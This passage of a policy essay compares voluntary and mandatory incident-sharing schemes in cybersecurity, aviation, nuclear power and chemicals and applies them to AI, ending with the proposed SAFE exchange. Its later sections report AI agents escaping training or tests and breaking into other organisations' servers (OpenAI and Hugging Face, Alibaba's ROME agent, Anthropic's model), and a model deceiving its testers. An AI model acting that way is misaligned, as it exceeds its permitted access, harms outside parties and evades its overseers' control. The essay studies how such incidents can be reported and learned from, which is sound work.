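Gal-Or and Ghose reach a more hopeful result by adding competition and customers. In their model, two firms sell rival products. Each decides how much to spend on security and how much information to share, then sets its price. Sharing reassures the customers of both firms, so demand for both products can rise. But a firm that shares more also runs a greater risk that news of its breaches will leak and drive customers to its rival.

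If the reassurance is strong enough, sharing and spending are strategic complements, meaning that when one firm does more of either, the other's best response is to do more of both. Large firms gain most because the benefit grows with sales. Firms also share more when customers can easily switch between their products. A firm that commits before a rival enters the market shares more than it would if both chose at the same time.

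The result depends on two conditions. If a rival's openness puts customers off instead of reassuring them, neither firm shares anything. And if security costs grow with each unit sold, sharing lowers the rival's costs and lets it cut its prices. When this effect is large, one firm responds to the other sharing more by sharing less, which brings back something like the free-riding in the earlier model.

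Frontier developers are large and customers can switch between their products fairly easily, so the model suggests that they would share readily if customers saw sharing as a sign of care rather than trouble. But Gal-Or and Ghose find that even under good conditions, firms share less than is best for society because they ignore part of the benefit to rivals and customers.

Some of the firms' gain in this model comes from weaker price competition, which is one reason meetings between rivals raise antitrust concerns. Gal-Or and Ghose suggest that the law should let a sharing body coordinate its members' security but forbid those members from colluding on prices.

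### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 does much the same. It shields private firms from lawsuits over sharing threat indicators or measures for detecting and blocking attacks, if they follow its procedures. Competitors may exchange this information for security purposes without breaking antitrust law, though they still may not fix prices, divide up markets or swap customer lists. The public can't use freedom-of-information requests to obtain what a firm gives the government, and regulators can't use it to take action against the firm's lawful activities. In return, firms must remove personal information not directly related to the threat before sharing, according to IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025).

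This safe harbour is narrow. It shields companies from liability for sharing information but not for the breach, so customers whose data a hacker stole can still sue. It also covers information about attacks better than information about accidents. If an AI agent escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers, the addresses and techniques it used would probably qualify for protection. An explanation of how its training had gone wrong probably would not, although other developers might find that more useful.

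### Automated Indicator Sharing

The Act also required the Department of Homeland Security to build a system for receiving threat information from outside the federal government. In 2016 the department launched Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now runs. Participants' computers send indicators in a standard format, and AIS passes them on in real time to agencies, companies, ISACs and foreign partners. The service is free, and outside organisations only have to sign the terms of use to receive the public feed.

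*CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the DHS inspector general, gives the annual totals, which include defensive measures as well as indicators.

| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
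| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The inspector general's previous report, in September 2024, highlighted that between 2020 and 2022 the number of participants fell from 304 to 135 and the number of indicators fell by 93%. The annual figures don't suggest that sharing collapsed because members left. Half of the participants left in 2021, but the number of indicators fell by only 18% that year. It then fell by 92% in 2022, when the number of participants fell by just 10%.

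A single federal agency accounts for almost all of the 2022 collapse. It had been sharing about 9 million indicators, and when it stopped, the federal part of AIS shrank by 99%. A hundred more ordinary members would not have made up the loss. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* quotes the 2024 report, which attributed the agency's withdrawal to "unspecified security concerns" about transferring information from its own system to AIS. The agency does not seem to have been free-riding or waiting for others to join.

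The recovery in 2024 also came from one participant, a private cybersecurity platform that joined in March. It added more than 4 million indicators to each of the two main collections, which was 83% of the federal collection and 89% of the public one. Without it, the year's total would have been below 2.3 million. The platform passes on what its own customers contribute, so AIS may cover many more organisations than its membership count shows, but it would lose all of them at once if the platform left.

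The reasons so many members left are less clear. The 2024 report attributed the losses to CISA, which had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors and paused its outreach in May 2022 without explanation. One major organisation discovered AIS only through its own research. But the biggest loss of members came in 2021, before the pause. Poor-quality information may have contributed more. DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the quality of threat information in 2019 and 2020, even as membership grew. Members lose little by leaving a feed of stale addresses that come with no explanation. Some departures may also matter less than they seem to, since federal agencies can receive AIS data through another CISA service.

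The auditors asked 135 participants for their views on AIS, and only 10 responded, none of them federal agencies. Those interviewed said AIS was useful, but members that had stopped paying attention to the feed were probably less likely to answer.

*Cybersecurity* (2025), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, is more favourable to the Act and concludes that it contributed positively to sharing. The early growth of AIS fits that view, as outside participants rose from 74 in 2016 to 252 in 2020. But the same legal protection was in force when more than half of them left, so fear of lawsuits can't easily explain the decline. The safe harbour may have helped firms to join, but it gave them no particular reason to share information.

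One way around this is to make contribution automatic. IC OIG describes a Department of Energy programme that gathers indicators through devices at the edge of networks, so participants do not have to decide each time whether to share. This works for indicators because machines can recognise them. Incident accounts are harder to automate because someone has to write them, and a lawyer will usually want to review them before they are shared.

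### A safe harbour with an expiry date

The 2015 Act originally ran until 30 September 2025. Congress let it lapse during the government shutdown that began the next day, and the bill that ended the shutdown in November revived it until 30 January 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports a second lapse, which probably came just after the January deadline. Congress then extended the Act to the end of September, and later to 11 December 2026. It is still in force as of 5 December.

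DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill. The main obstacle has been in the Senate. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will not accept a long-term renewal without a provision on speech.

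Bloomberg Government's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025) reported that CISA would keep AIS running if the Act lapsed. The Act's protections continue to cover information that firms shared before a lapse, but not anything they send during it. CISA officials told the inspector general's auditors that the volume of indicators would probably fall if the Act expired.

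The repeated deadlines may do harm even while the Act is in force. A company deciding whether to build an automated feed has to plan several years ahead, but its lawyers can promise protection only for the next few weeks. In The IT Nerd's *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (2026), Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State calls short-term renewals counterproductive for this kind of cooperation. An AI safe harbour with a short expiry date would have the same weakness.

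### CIRCIA and the turn to compulsion

While the voluntary system was losing members, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which requires covered organisations to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the law to concerns after major attacks on the software company SolarWinds and on Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast. The government had relied on victims to come forward and had no clear picture of the threats to US networks.

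CIRCIA applies to organisations in critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy, water, health care and finance, but leaves CISA to define which ones. In April 2024, CISA proposed covering organisations in 16 sectors if they exceed the government's small-business size limits, plus some smaller ones that meet sector-specific tests. CISA estimated that this would include about 316,000 organisations, roughly 3,000 times the number of participants in AIS.

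CIRCIA combines the duty to report with a safe harbour that is stronger in one respect than the 2015 Act's. Plaintiffs can't use a CIRCIA report as evidence or demand it in a lawsuit, though they can still seek the underlying facts by other means. If an organisation doesn't report, CISA can ask it for information, then issue a subpoena, and finally have the Justice Department take it to court. Reporting is therefore less risky for a firm, and a firm that hides an incident could face enforcement if CISA hears of it from someone else.

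The most common objection is duplication. AMPYX CYBER's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) points out that a utility may have to report one incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions. The people writing these reports may also be the ones restoring the system. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross replied that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule around existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The final text is not yet public, so his answer cannot yet be checked.

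The mandate also sends reports to the government, not to other firms. A hospital benefits from another hospital's report only if CISA turns it into a useful warning quickly enough, and the quality problems at AIS give some reason to doubt that it will. ISACs would therefore still have a role under CIRCIA, as would the Frontier Model Forum if AI developers faced a similar law.

The reporting duties take effect only with a final rule, which the department had planned to issue by October 2025 (GAO, 2024). CISA missed that date and sent the rule to the White House on 1 October 2026 (Paubox, *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House*, 2026). The rule was still awaiting review on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). Reporting under CIRCIA therefore remained voluntary more than four years after Congress voted to make it mandatory,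 and CISA was still adding questions to its existing form.

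## Aviation, nuclear power and chemicals: three older voluntary schemes

US aviation has run voluntary and compulsory reporting side by side for 50 years. The voluntary part began after TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, on 1 December 1974, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts, there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

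The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975 but had NASA receive the reports. The FAA recognised that its power to punish would discourage people from trusting the programme, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the US pilots' association AOPA. NASA can't fine anyone or suspend a licence. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

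### One pilot's mistake near Monterey

NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), an issue of the system's monthly newsletter, includes a report from a private pilot flying alone up the California coast. The pilot asked air traffic control at least four times to cross the controlled airspace around Monterey, got no answer, and descended to pass under its outer ring. Uneasy about flying low over water beyond gliding distance of land, the pilot then turned to follow the shoreline and strayed half a mile into the core of the airspace, which reaches down to the ground. The pilot noticed, turned round and left after about a minute. Nobody was hurt, and no controller called about it.

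A pilot in this position can send NASA a form online or by post. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and may phone the pilot to clear up details. They remove anything that could identify the people involved. NASA date-stamps the part of the form with the pilot's name on it and returns it as proof of filing, without keeping a copy. It also destroys the original report.

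If the FAA learns of the mistake from another source, such as a controller, it can still open a case and record a violation, but it cannot use the report itself as evidence. It also will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot can show the stamped strip and meets the conditions in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The violation must have been unintentional, and it must not have involved a crime or an accident or shown that the pilot was unfit to fly. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years, and the pilot must have filed the report within 10 days of the violation or of the date when they should have noticed it.

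The waiver helps a pilot only if the FAA learns of the mistake from a source other than the pilot's report, because a pilot whose mistake nobody noticed would escape punishment without filing one.

The Monterey pilot blamed the mistake partly on poor radio reception along that stretch of coast, and suggested putting a transceiver on a ridge south of Carmel. When NASA's analysts see a hazard that an airport or the FAA could fix, they send an alert, as they did 35 times in June 2026. NASA cannot make anyone act on these alerts. Los Angeles airport did respond to a 2023 notice, agreeing to enlarge and move a painted marking that was hard to see in bad weather.

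NASA puts selected reports in a public database, so pilots who never file can learn from those who do. ASRS is therefore an additive scheme that supplies a public good, and it ought to invite free-riding. The waiver counters that by giving each reporter a private benefit, because only a pilot who has filed has a strip to show the FAA. Filing also takes very little effort.

### Why report counts do not measure danger

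ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days, and its total since 1976 has passed 2.3 million. It received 8,846 reports in February 2026. NASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (2026) shows that it received 9,881 in April. In June it received 11,992, nearly half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots. Monthly reports therefore rose by about a third between February and June, although flying did not become a third more dangerous. Annual reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

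A count of voluntary reports depends on how many events occur and what share of them people report. Suppose airspace violations fall from 1,000 a year to 800, while the share that pilots report rises from 10% to 20%. The count then rises from 100 to 160, even though there are fewer violations. The FAA warns users of the database that awareness and motivation differ considerably between parts of the aviation community, and that the reports generally should not be used to determine trends. It recommends using them to identify hazards, for which one good report can be enough.

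The law requires reports of more serious events. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (1988) requires an aircraft's operator to immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, of any accident that causes death, serious injury or substantial damage. The operator must also preserve the wreckage and records. ASRS offers no protection for accidents or crimes, and NASA forwards any report of either to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

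The duty extends to some near misses, such as in-flight fires and certain control failures, which operators must report even if nobody is hurt. Airlines must also report landing on a taxiway, or having to swerve or brake to avoid another aircraft on a runway. Aviation therefore gives some support to both sides of the dispute over near misses in AI. Its regulators required reporting for a short list of precursor events, as GovAI would, and left the many more lesser events to a voluntary channel, as the Frontier Model Forum prefers.

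Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting in nine hazardous industries and found that few systems are designed for both learning and accountability, because the two aims require opposite designs. The FAA alone runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. Using several channels can make coverage nearly complete. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems, where at least ten other sources supplement the main one.

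### How the nuclear institute reached every operator

ASRS relies on individuals, who can take part one report at a time. The nuclear industry needed whole companies to let other companies inspect their plants.

The nuclear industry too had failed to pass on a warning. Jack Devanney, a blogger critical of nuclear regulation, writes that the Davis-Besse plant had essentially the same failure 18 months before Three Mile Island. A shift supervisor there worked out what was happening and prevented any damage, but the rest of the industry did not hear about it. In March 1979 the operators at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, faced the same problem, and part of the reactor core melted.

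That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants and set standards. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first in-depth account of what followed, the political scientist Joseph Rees judges it a surprising success for self-regulation. Before the accident, Rees writes, each utility behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards they saw the least safe utility as a threat to all the others, because another meltdown could turn the public against every reactor in the country.

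This weakest-link problem gave careful utilities a strong reason to bring the careless ones in, but careless utilities had less reason to join because they had the most to lose from inspections. Shared danger alone probably doesn't explain why every operator joined and stayed.

*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the report by the US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes the pressures on US nuclear plant operators. At that time, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspected each of the 66 US nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20, including experts on loan from other utilities. It then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10% to 15% got a 3 or 4. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given a site that grade since the late 1980s.

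Once a year INPO's president met privately with the 26 utility chief executives and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had scored a 4 had to explain why on the spot. At dinner afterwards, before a larger audience, INPO named and congratulated only the plants with a 1. The public never saw the grades. This confidentiality presumably made the inspections franker, but it also meant that outsiders could not tell a good plant from a mediocre one.

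Utilities also had financial reasons to earn good grades and stay in INPO. They insured their plants against on-site losses through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that the industry owns. Its staff could read the grades at INPO's office, and it charged highly rated plants less. Membership in INPO was legally voluntary, but a utility that left would have had to show the insurer that it had arranged equally good oversight, which none had ever tried to do. The commission thought the insurer's board would quickly discuss dropping any utility that left.

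The third pressure came from the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), because INPO told it about serious problems at particular plants. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety failings at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where workers had been sleeping on the job. INPO was not satisfied with the company's response, and its concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a restart plan, a panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO could not have closed the plant by itself, but the other utilities learned that it could help force out a company's top executives.

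A typical US reactor produced about 63% of its maximum possible output in the 1980s and about 91% by 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, which reports testimony by INPO's president. Automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor to none at the average reactor, and workers' routine radiation exposure fell by a factor of six.

It is uncertain how much of this is due to INPO. Every operator belonged, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC regulated the same plants throughout. Devanney thinks highly of INPO's inspectors but attributes much of the rise in output to demand catching up with an overbuilt industry. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. The Peach Bottom case is good evidence that INPO could act against a member,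 at least with the regulator's help.

A voluntary scheme that covers every current operator may not attract new ones. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that every US utility with a nuclear plant still belongs to INPO. But of the nine companies in the Department of Energy's pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join soon. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors.

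Many of these companies have only designs, so they have no operating plant to insure and have not yet saved money by avoiding a shutdown. (INPO estimates that recovering from even a simple shutdown costs roughly $10 million.) Insurers may lead them to join later. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to reduce its own inspections, and its chair has justified such plans by citing the industry's strong safety culture. That may be true of the existing plants, but it is little evidence about companies that have never run one. INPO's influence has also depended partly on the backing of an active regulator.

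### Responsible Care and adverse selection

In 1984, a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies responded by developing a programme called Responsible Care, which the main US trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted in 1989. Members promised to follow codes of practice on health, safety and the environment.

The motive was similar to the utilities'. Jennifer Nash surveyed the environmental codes of US trade associations and found that such codes emerged only in industries the public distrusted or considered inherently unsafe. She also points out that companies can get many of an association's benefits, such as its lobbying, without joining.

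In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members became cleaner by comparing them with other US chemical companies, using the figures on toxic releases that plants must file with the government. They adjusted for plant size and type of production because large plants and those in dirtier lines of business release more. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. Pollution fell across the industry as a whole, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

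*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses two problems besides free-riding. One is moral hazard, in which a company may make less effort after joining because membership protects its reputation. The other is adverse selection, in which the companies with the worst records are the most eager to join.

Suppose dues cost 1, and the scheme's logo is worth 3 to a company with a poor record but only 0.5 to one that people already trust. If nobody checks on members, the poor performer gains 2 by joining and the trusted company loses 0.5, so only the poor performer joins. Now suppose auditors make every member meet the code, which would cost the poor performer another 4. It would then lose 2 by joining, so it stays out. Because the logo now shows that a company meets the code, it might be worth 2 to the trusted company, which gains 1 and joins.

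In this example, sanctions make the logo a more reliable sign of safety, but they also leave the most dangerous plant outside the scheme. Nuclear utilities avoided that outcome because a poor performer could not easily leave INPO and keep its insurance. The chemical industry had no similar way to keep its members from leaving.

Adverse selection also makes the study harder to interpret. Companies with poor records have more easy improvements to make, so we might expect members to have improved faster even if the scheme did nothing. The finding that they didn't would then count more heavily against the scheme. But some may have had poor records because their plants were old and expensive to clean up. Separating these effects would require a reason for joining that was unrelated to a company's own pollution.

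By 2002 the scheme was changing. In reply to the research, the industry said it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. King and Lenox's result predates any requirement for outside certification, so it does not apply to the reformed scheme. The effect of certification is hard to isolate because, once it is a condition of membership, there are no uncertified members for comparison, and non-members differ from members in other ways.

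The oil spill commission's chapter also cites later analysis that attributes the programme's success more to peer pressure than to the association's power to expel members. At industry meetings, executives of leading companies pressed the laggards to adopt the codes and keep to them. This seems to conflict with King and Lenox, but the two may be measuring different outcomes, since peer pressure can persuade a company to adopt a code without reducing its emissions.

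| | Aviation (ASRS) | Nuclear power (INPO) | Chemicals (Responsible Care before 2002) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Who receives the information** | NASA, which removes names and publishes lessons | INPO, which shares grades with chief executives and the insurer, and serious problems with the regulator | The trade association, with no outside certification |
| **What members gain** | No fine or suspension for an honest mistake | Insurance, lower premiums, fewer shutdowns | A better public image |
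| **What happens to laggards** | No waiver if the FAA learns of the mistake | Pressure from other executives, higher premiums, possible shutdown | Some peer pressure, but little formal penalty |

### What carries over to AI developers

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) find in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* that industry consortia were key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power, and they draw lessons for AI from both industries. Voluntary schemes would look somewhat worse if the paper had also included chemicals. Even in aviation and nuclear power, their success relied on conditions that AI developers may not share.

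*Safe for Whom?*, a CircleID essay by the former UN official and pilot Gabriel Accascina, recommends ASRS as a model for AI. Accascina once filed a report himself after accidentally clipping restricted airspace. A reader, Justin Philip Flores, raised the most serious difficulty in the comments, which is that controllers and military radar operators can see what aircraft are doing without anyone's report. An AI oversight body that depends on developers to volunteer evidence has no such independent way to detect incidents.

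This objection is a good one because of how the waiver works. A reporter gains from it only if the probability of getting caught anyway, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the cost of reporting. Say a pilot has a 30% chance of getting caught, faces a penalty of 10 and loses 0.5 by filing. The waiver is then worth 3, and the pilot files. A developer might face a penalty of 100 but have only a 2% chance of getting caught, because the sole record of the incident is in its own test logs. For the developer the waiver is worth 2, and if reporting costs 5 in bad publicity and legal fees, it keeps quiet. At a 10% chance of getting caught, the waiver would be worth 10 and the developer would report. (These numbers are invented, and they leave out any wish to do the right thing.)

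The risks of reporting would also be hard to reduce. The FAA can promise to waive its own penalties, but a similar promise from one AI regulator would not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing. The safe harbours now proposed for developers would therefore have to cover more than the regulator's own fines. Removing names from reports would also do little to hide who filed them, because there are so few AI developers, whereas a pilot is one of hundreds of thousands.

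However, pilots also report things that no radar would have shown. In one account published in June 2026, a pilot taking off from a small airfield with no control tower found a pickup truck on the runway. An airport employee had let someone drive out to look for a hubcap. The pilot just managed to lift off over the truck and reported the incident to NASA, despite having no obvious violation to be forgiven. When reporting is easy and safe enough, some people will do it because they want the problem fixed. Engineers at an AI company may have the same motive, but the company's lawyers will usually have a say in what it reports.

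AI developers do not always hold the only evidence of a failure. Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's models in its systems before OpenAI did. Outsiders are most likely to catch an agent that reaches somebody else's servers, but they have almost no chance of catching a model that deceives its testers inside the company. A waiver like the FAA's might therefore work for escapes but do little for internal failures, unless auditors or evaluators have access to the logs.

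INPO looks like a closer fit for AI, since frontier developers are few and an accident at one could turn the public against all of them. But its inspections relied on experts borrowed from other utilities, most of which served separate regions and did not compete for customers. In an AI version, one lab's engineers would examine a direct rival's unreleased models. The oil spill commission saw a similar problem in offshore drilling, where technology was changing quickly and companies feared exposing trade secrets. It still recommended a safety institute for the oil industry, and noted that the government could require companies to join as a condition of drilling in federal waters.

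That condition would make it expensive for oil companies to stay outside, as the insurer did for nuclear utilities. Lawfare argues for a similar body in AI that would write binding rules for its members under federal supervision, as FINRA does for US stockbrokers. It reports that every major frontier lab except xAI already belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, but the Forum has no legal authority and cannot make a lab join.

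## AI incident databases and the proposed industry exchange

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018. He thought that AI companies, unlike the aviation and nuclear power industries, had no shared record of failures and kept repeating one another's mistakes. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, helped him start the database, and the Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it.

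Anyone can submit a public report, usually a news article, of a harm or near miss involving AI. Editors check it against the database's criteria and group reports about the same event into one numbered incident. The database passed 1,000 incidents in 2025.

The OECD uses software for the same job. Its AI incidents monitor scans news articles from around the world, picks out those that seem to describe an AI failure, and groups the ones about the same event. It has logged thousands of events, far more than McGregor's editors have, but the gap reflects the difference in method more than how often AI fails.

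Both are good at finding harm that happens in public. McGregor notes that the Guardian used the database's analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached "industrial scale". He also mentions a camera that mistook the writing on a pedestrian's shirt for a number plate, and a companion chatbot that allegedly influenced a teenager towards suicide.

Failures inside a company seldom reach the news. In the comments on Accascina's CircleID essay, Flores describes an agent called ROME that escaped while Alibaba was training it. A cloud firewall detected the activity, and the training team at first thought it was an ordinary security breach. They traced it to the agent only by matching the firewall's timestamps with their training records. The team mentioned the episode in a much longer research paper, and the media took months to notice.

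An incident database built from news reports can greatly understate the proportion of near misses. Suppose AI systems cause 100 public harms and 1,000 internal near misses in a year, and the press reports 30% of the harms and 1% of the near misses. The database would then contain 30 harms and 10 near misses. Near misses would make up 25% of the database but 91% of the real total.

Both databases lack the near misses that nobody has made public. A broader definition of "incident" would not add them, because both databases already accept events that could have caused harm. Wei and Heim found no consensus definition as of July 2025, but their own working definition also includes near misses.

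Outside researchers could supply some of them, but they face obstacles. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, write that many researchers who find flaws in AI systems do not report them because they lack legal protection and a system for passing findings on. Others tell only one developer, even when the flaw affects several. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* adds that even experienced researchers often do not know where to send a report, and that many post their findings on social media instead. Longpre and Appel propose a central body that would take a standard report and send it to every affected company.

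### Why companies have not contributed

McGregor hoped that companies and governments would record their own incidents and share them through a network of linked databases. He never meant to rely on the news, but in June 2026 he wrote that after eight years the network had not formed as he had hoped.

He blames product liability more than indifference. Besides the verdict against Meta and Google, he cites a settlement by the companion chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide and a growing number of product liability suits against OpenAI.

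Governments could collect AI incident reports instead, as US agencies already do for plane crashes, drug side effects and dangerous products. McGregor thinks the difficulty is political. Most people accept that data on security flaws helps companies as well as the public, but data on harms can expose powerful companies to lawsuits. He therefore advises governments to start with AI security incidents, label them clearly as such, and broaden the collection once they have the staff and experience. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress that June, would define the main types of incident and create a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary steps.

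This is sensible advice for starting a government database, but the security label protects developers less than it might seem to. The company that reports an ordinary cyberattack is usually the victim, whereas a developer that reports its AI agent for breaking into another company's servers is responsible for the attacker. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face was plainly a security incident, but lawsuits still followed. Starting with security may therefore bring in more reports from victims than from developers.

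### Free-riding or liability?

Free-riding and fear of lawsuits should affect a company's internal record-keeping differently. A company that fears lawsuits has a reason to avoid keeping records of its faults, because a court can order it to hand them over. A free-rider has no such reason, because it gains from fixing its own faults. McGregor's remark that many companies log bugs and complaints without calling them harms fits fear of lawsuits better than free-riding. The remark is one person's impression, though he has spent eight years asking companies for such data.

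Removing the legal risk might still not produce many reports. As a hypothetical example, suppose that filing a report costs a company 2 in staff time and 8 in expected legal trouble, and that the company gains 1 from filing while other companies gain 10 between them. A complete safe harbour would cut the cost from 10 to 2, but the company would still lose 1 by filing, so it would file nothing and read its rivals' reports. Something similar happened with the federal exchange for cyber-threat indicators, where more than half of the outside participants left while they had legal protection for sharing.

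Liability is probably the bigger obstacle to reporting for now, and free-riding would remain a problem if liability were removed. A government could test this by offering a safe harbour for only one type of incident. If reports of that type rose and others did not, liability would have been holding them back. If nothing changed, the government would need to reward reporting or require it.

### What SAFE would require

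Some companies disclose serious failures despite the risk, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in July 2026. A commentary in Fortune (2026) credits both companies but objects that they still decide which failures matter and what the public should know. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would replace some of that discretion with agreed rules.

SAFE is a proposal from the Open Secure AI Alliance. The chipmaker Nvidia launched the alliance on 27 July, six days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, published the draft for comment on 4 August.

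According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would report any case where an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, or breaches confidential information. They would also have to report certain near misses and any agent that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission. A company could not excuse itself by saying it thought the target was part of a simulation.

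Some cases would still be hard to classify. For example, Anthropic's model submitted visa applications through a government website that anyone can use, so it is unclear whether this would count as unauthorised access.

| Deadline | What a member would do |
| --- | --- |
| As soon as possible | Tell the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
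| 4 business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Give an update on what it has done to fix the problem |

According to the draft quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, the 30-day report is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", which a company worried about disclosure could use to justify publishing nothing. The deadlines also do little about incidents that a company hasn't noticed. For example, Anthropic found its January incident in August, and a four-day limit would not have prompted it to look sooner.

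Members would also preserve evidence, including the prompts, a record of each tool the agent used, its credentials and the versions of the model and its safeguards. SAFE would compare cases, look for controls that keep failing and recommend fixes. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) lists some of the draft's suggested fixes for agents that accidentally reach real systems, including blocking all outgoing network connections by default and stopping the agent automatically when its permitted scope is unclear.

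The evidence rules create a problem that aviation mostly avoided. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's reporting system, and compared the software that runs an agent and logs its actions to a flight recorder. But NASA's system relies mainly on what pilots choose to write, and flight recorders are used in accident investigations, which are compulsory. SAFE would ask for evidence as detailed as a crash investigation's, but reporting would be voluntary and would not come with the waiver that gives pilots a reason to file.

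The newsletter TinyFish quotes the draft as saying that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and concludes that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the records a member had kept to help others learn. Confidentiality within SAFE would not prevent this. A member that followed the rules carefully might therefore be easier to sue than a company that never joined and kept poor logs.

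The alliance is relying on security teams to take part anyway, since they are used to sharing threat information. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". That is encouraging, but he probably hears from few of the lawyers who would have to approve a report.

The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) promises independent governance by people from across the AI industry and its users, with no single company or industry segment in control. It describes SAFE as a place for learning rather than blame or enforcement. The "duty to report" is a promise between members, and the paper sets no penalty for a member that reports late or never. Expulsion would be the natural sanction, but an expelled member would lose little if SAFE published its best lessons for everyone.

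### More than 120 members, three missing labs

By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 member organisations. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were not among them. Anthropic and OpenAI were the companies whose agents had just broken into other organisations' systems.

Some developers of large models belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance. StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* names Microsoft, Mistral and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, among the founders. Amazon joined on 4 August, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. The founding list included neither Meta nor any of the leading Chinese labs. Most other members are security firms, software companies and large businesses that use AI, such as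 Visa and Capital One.

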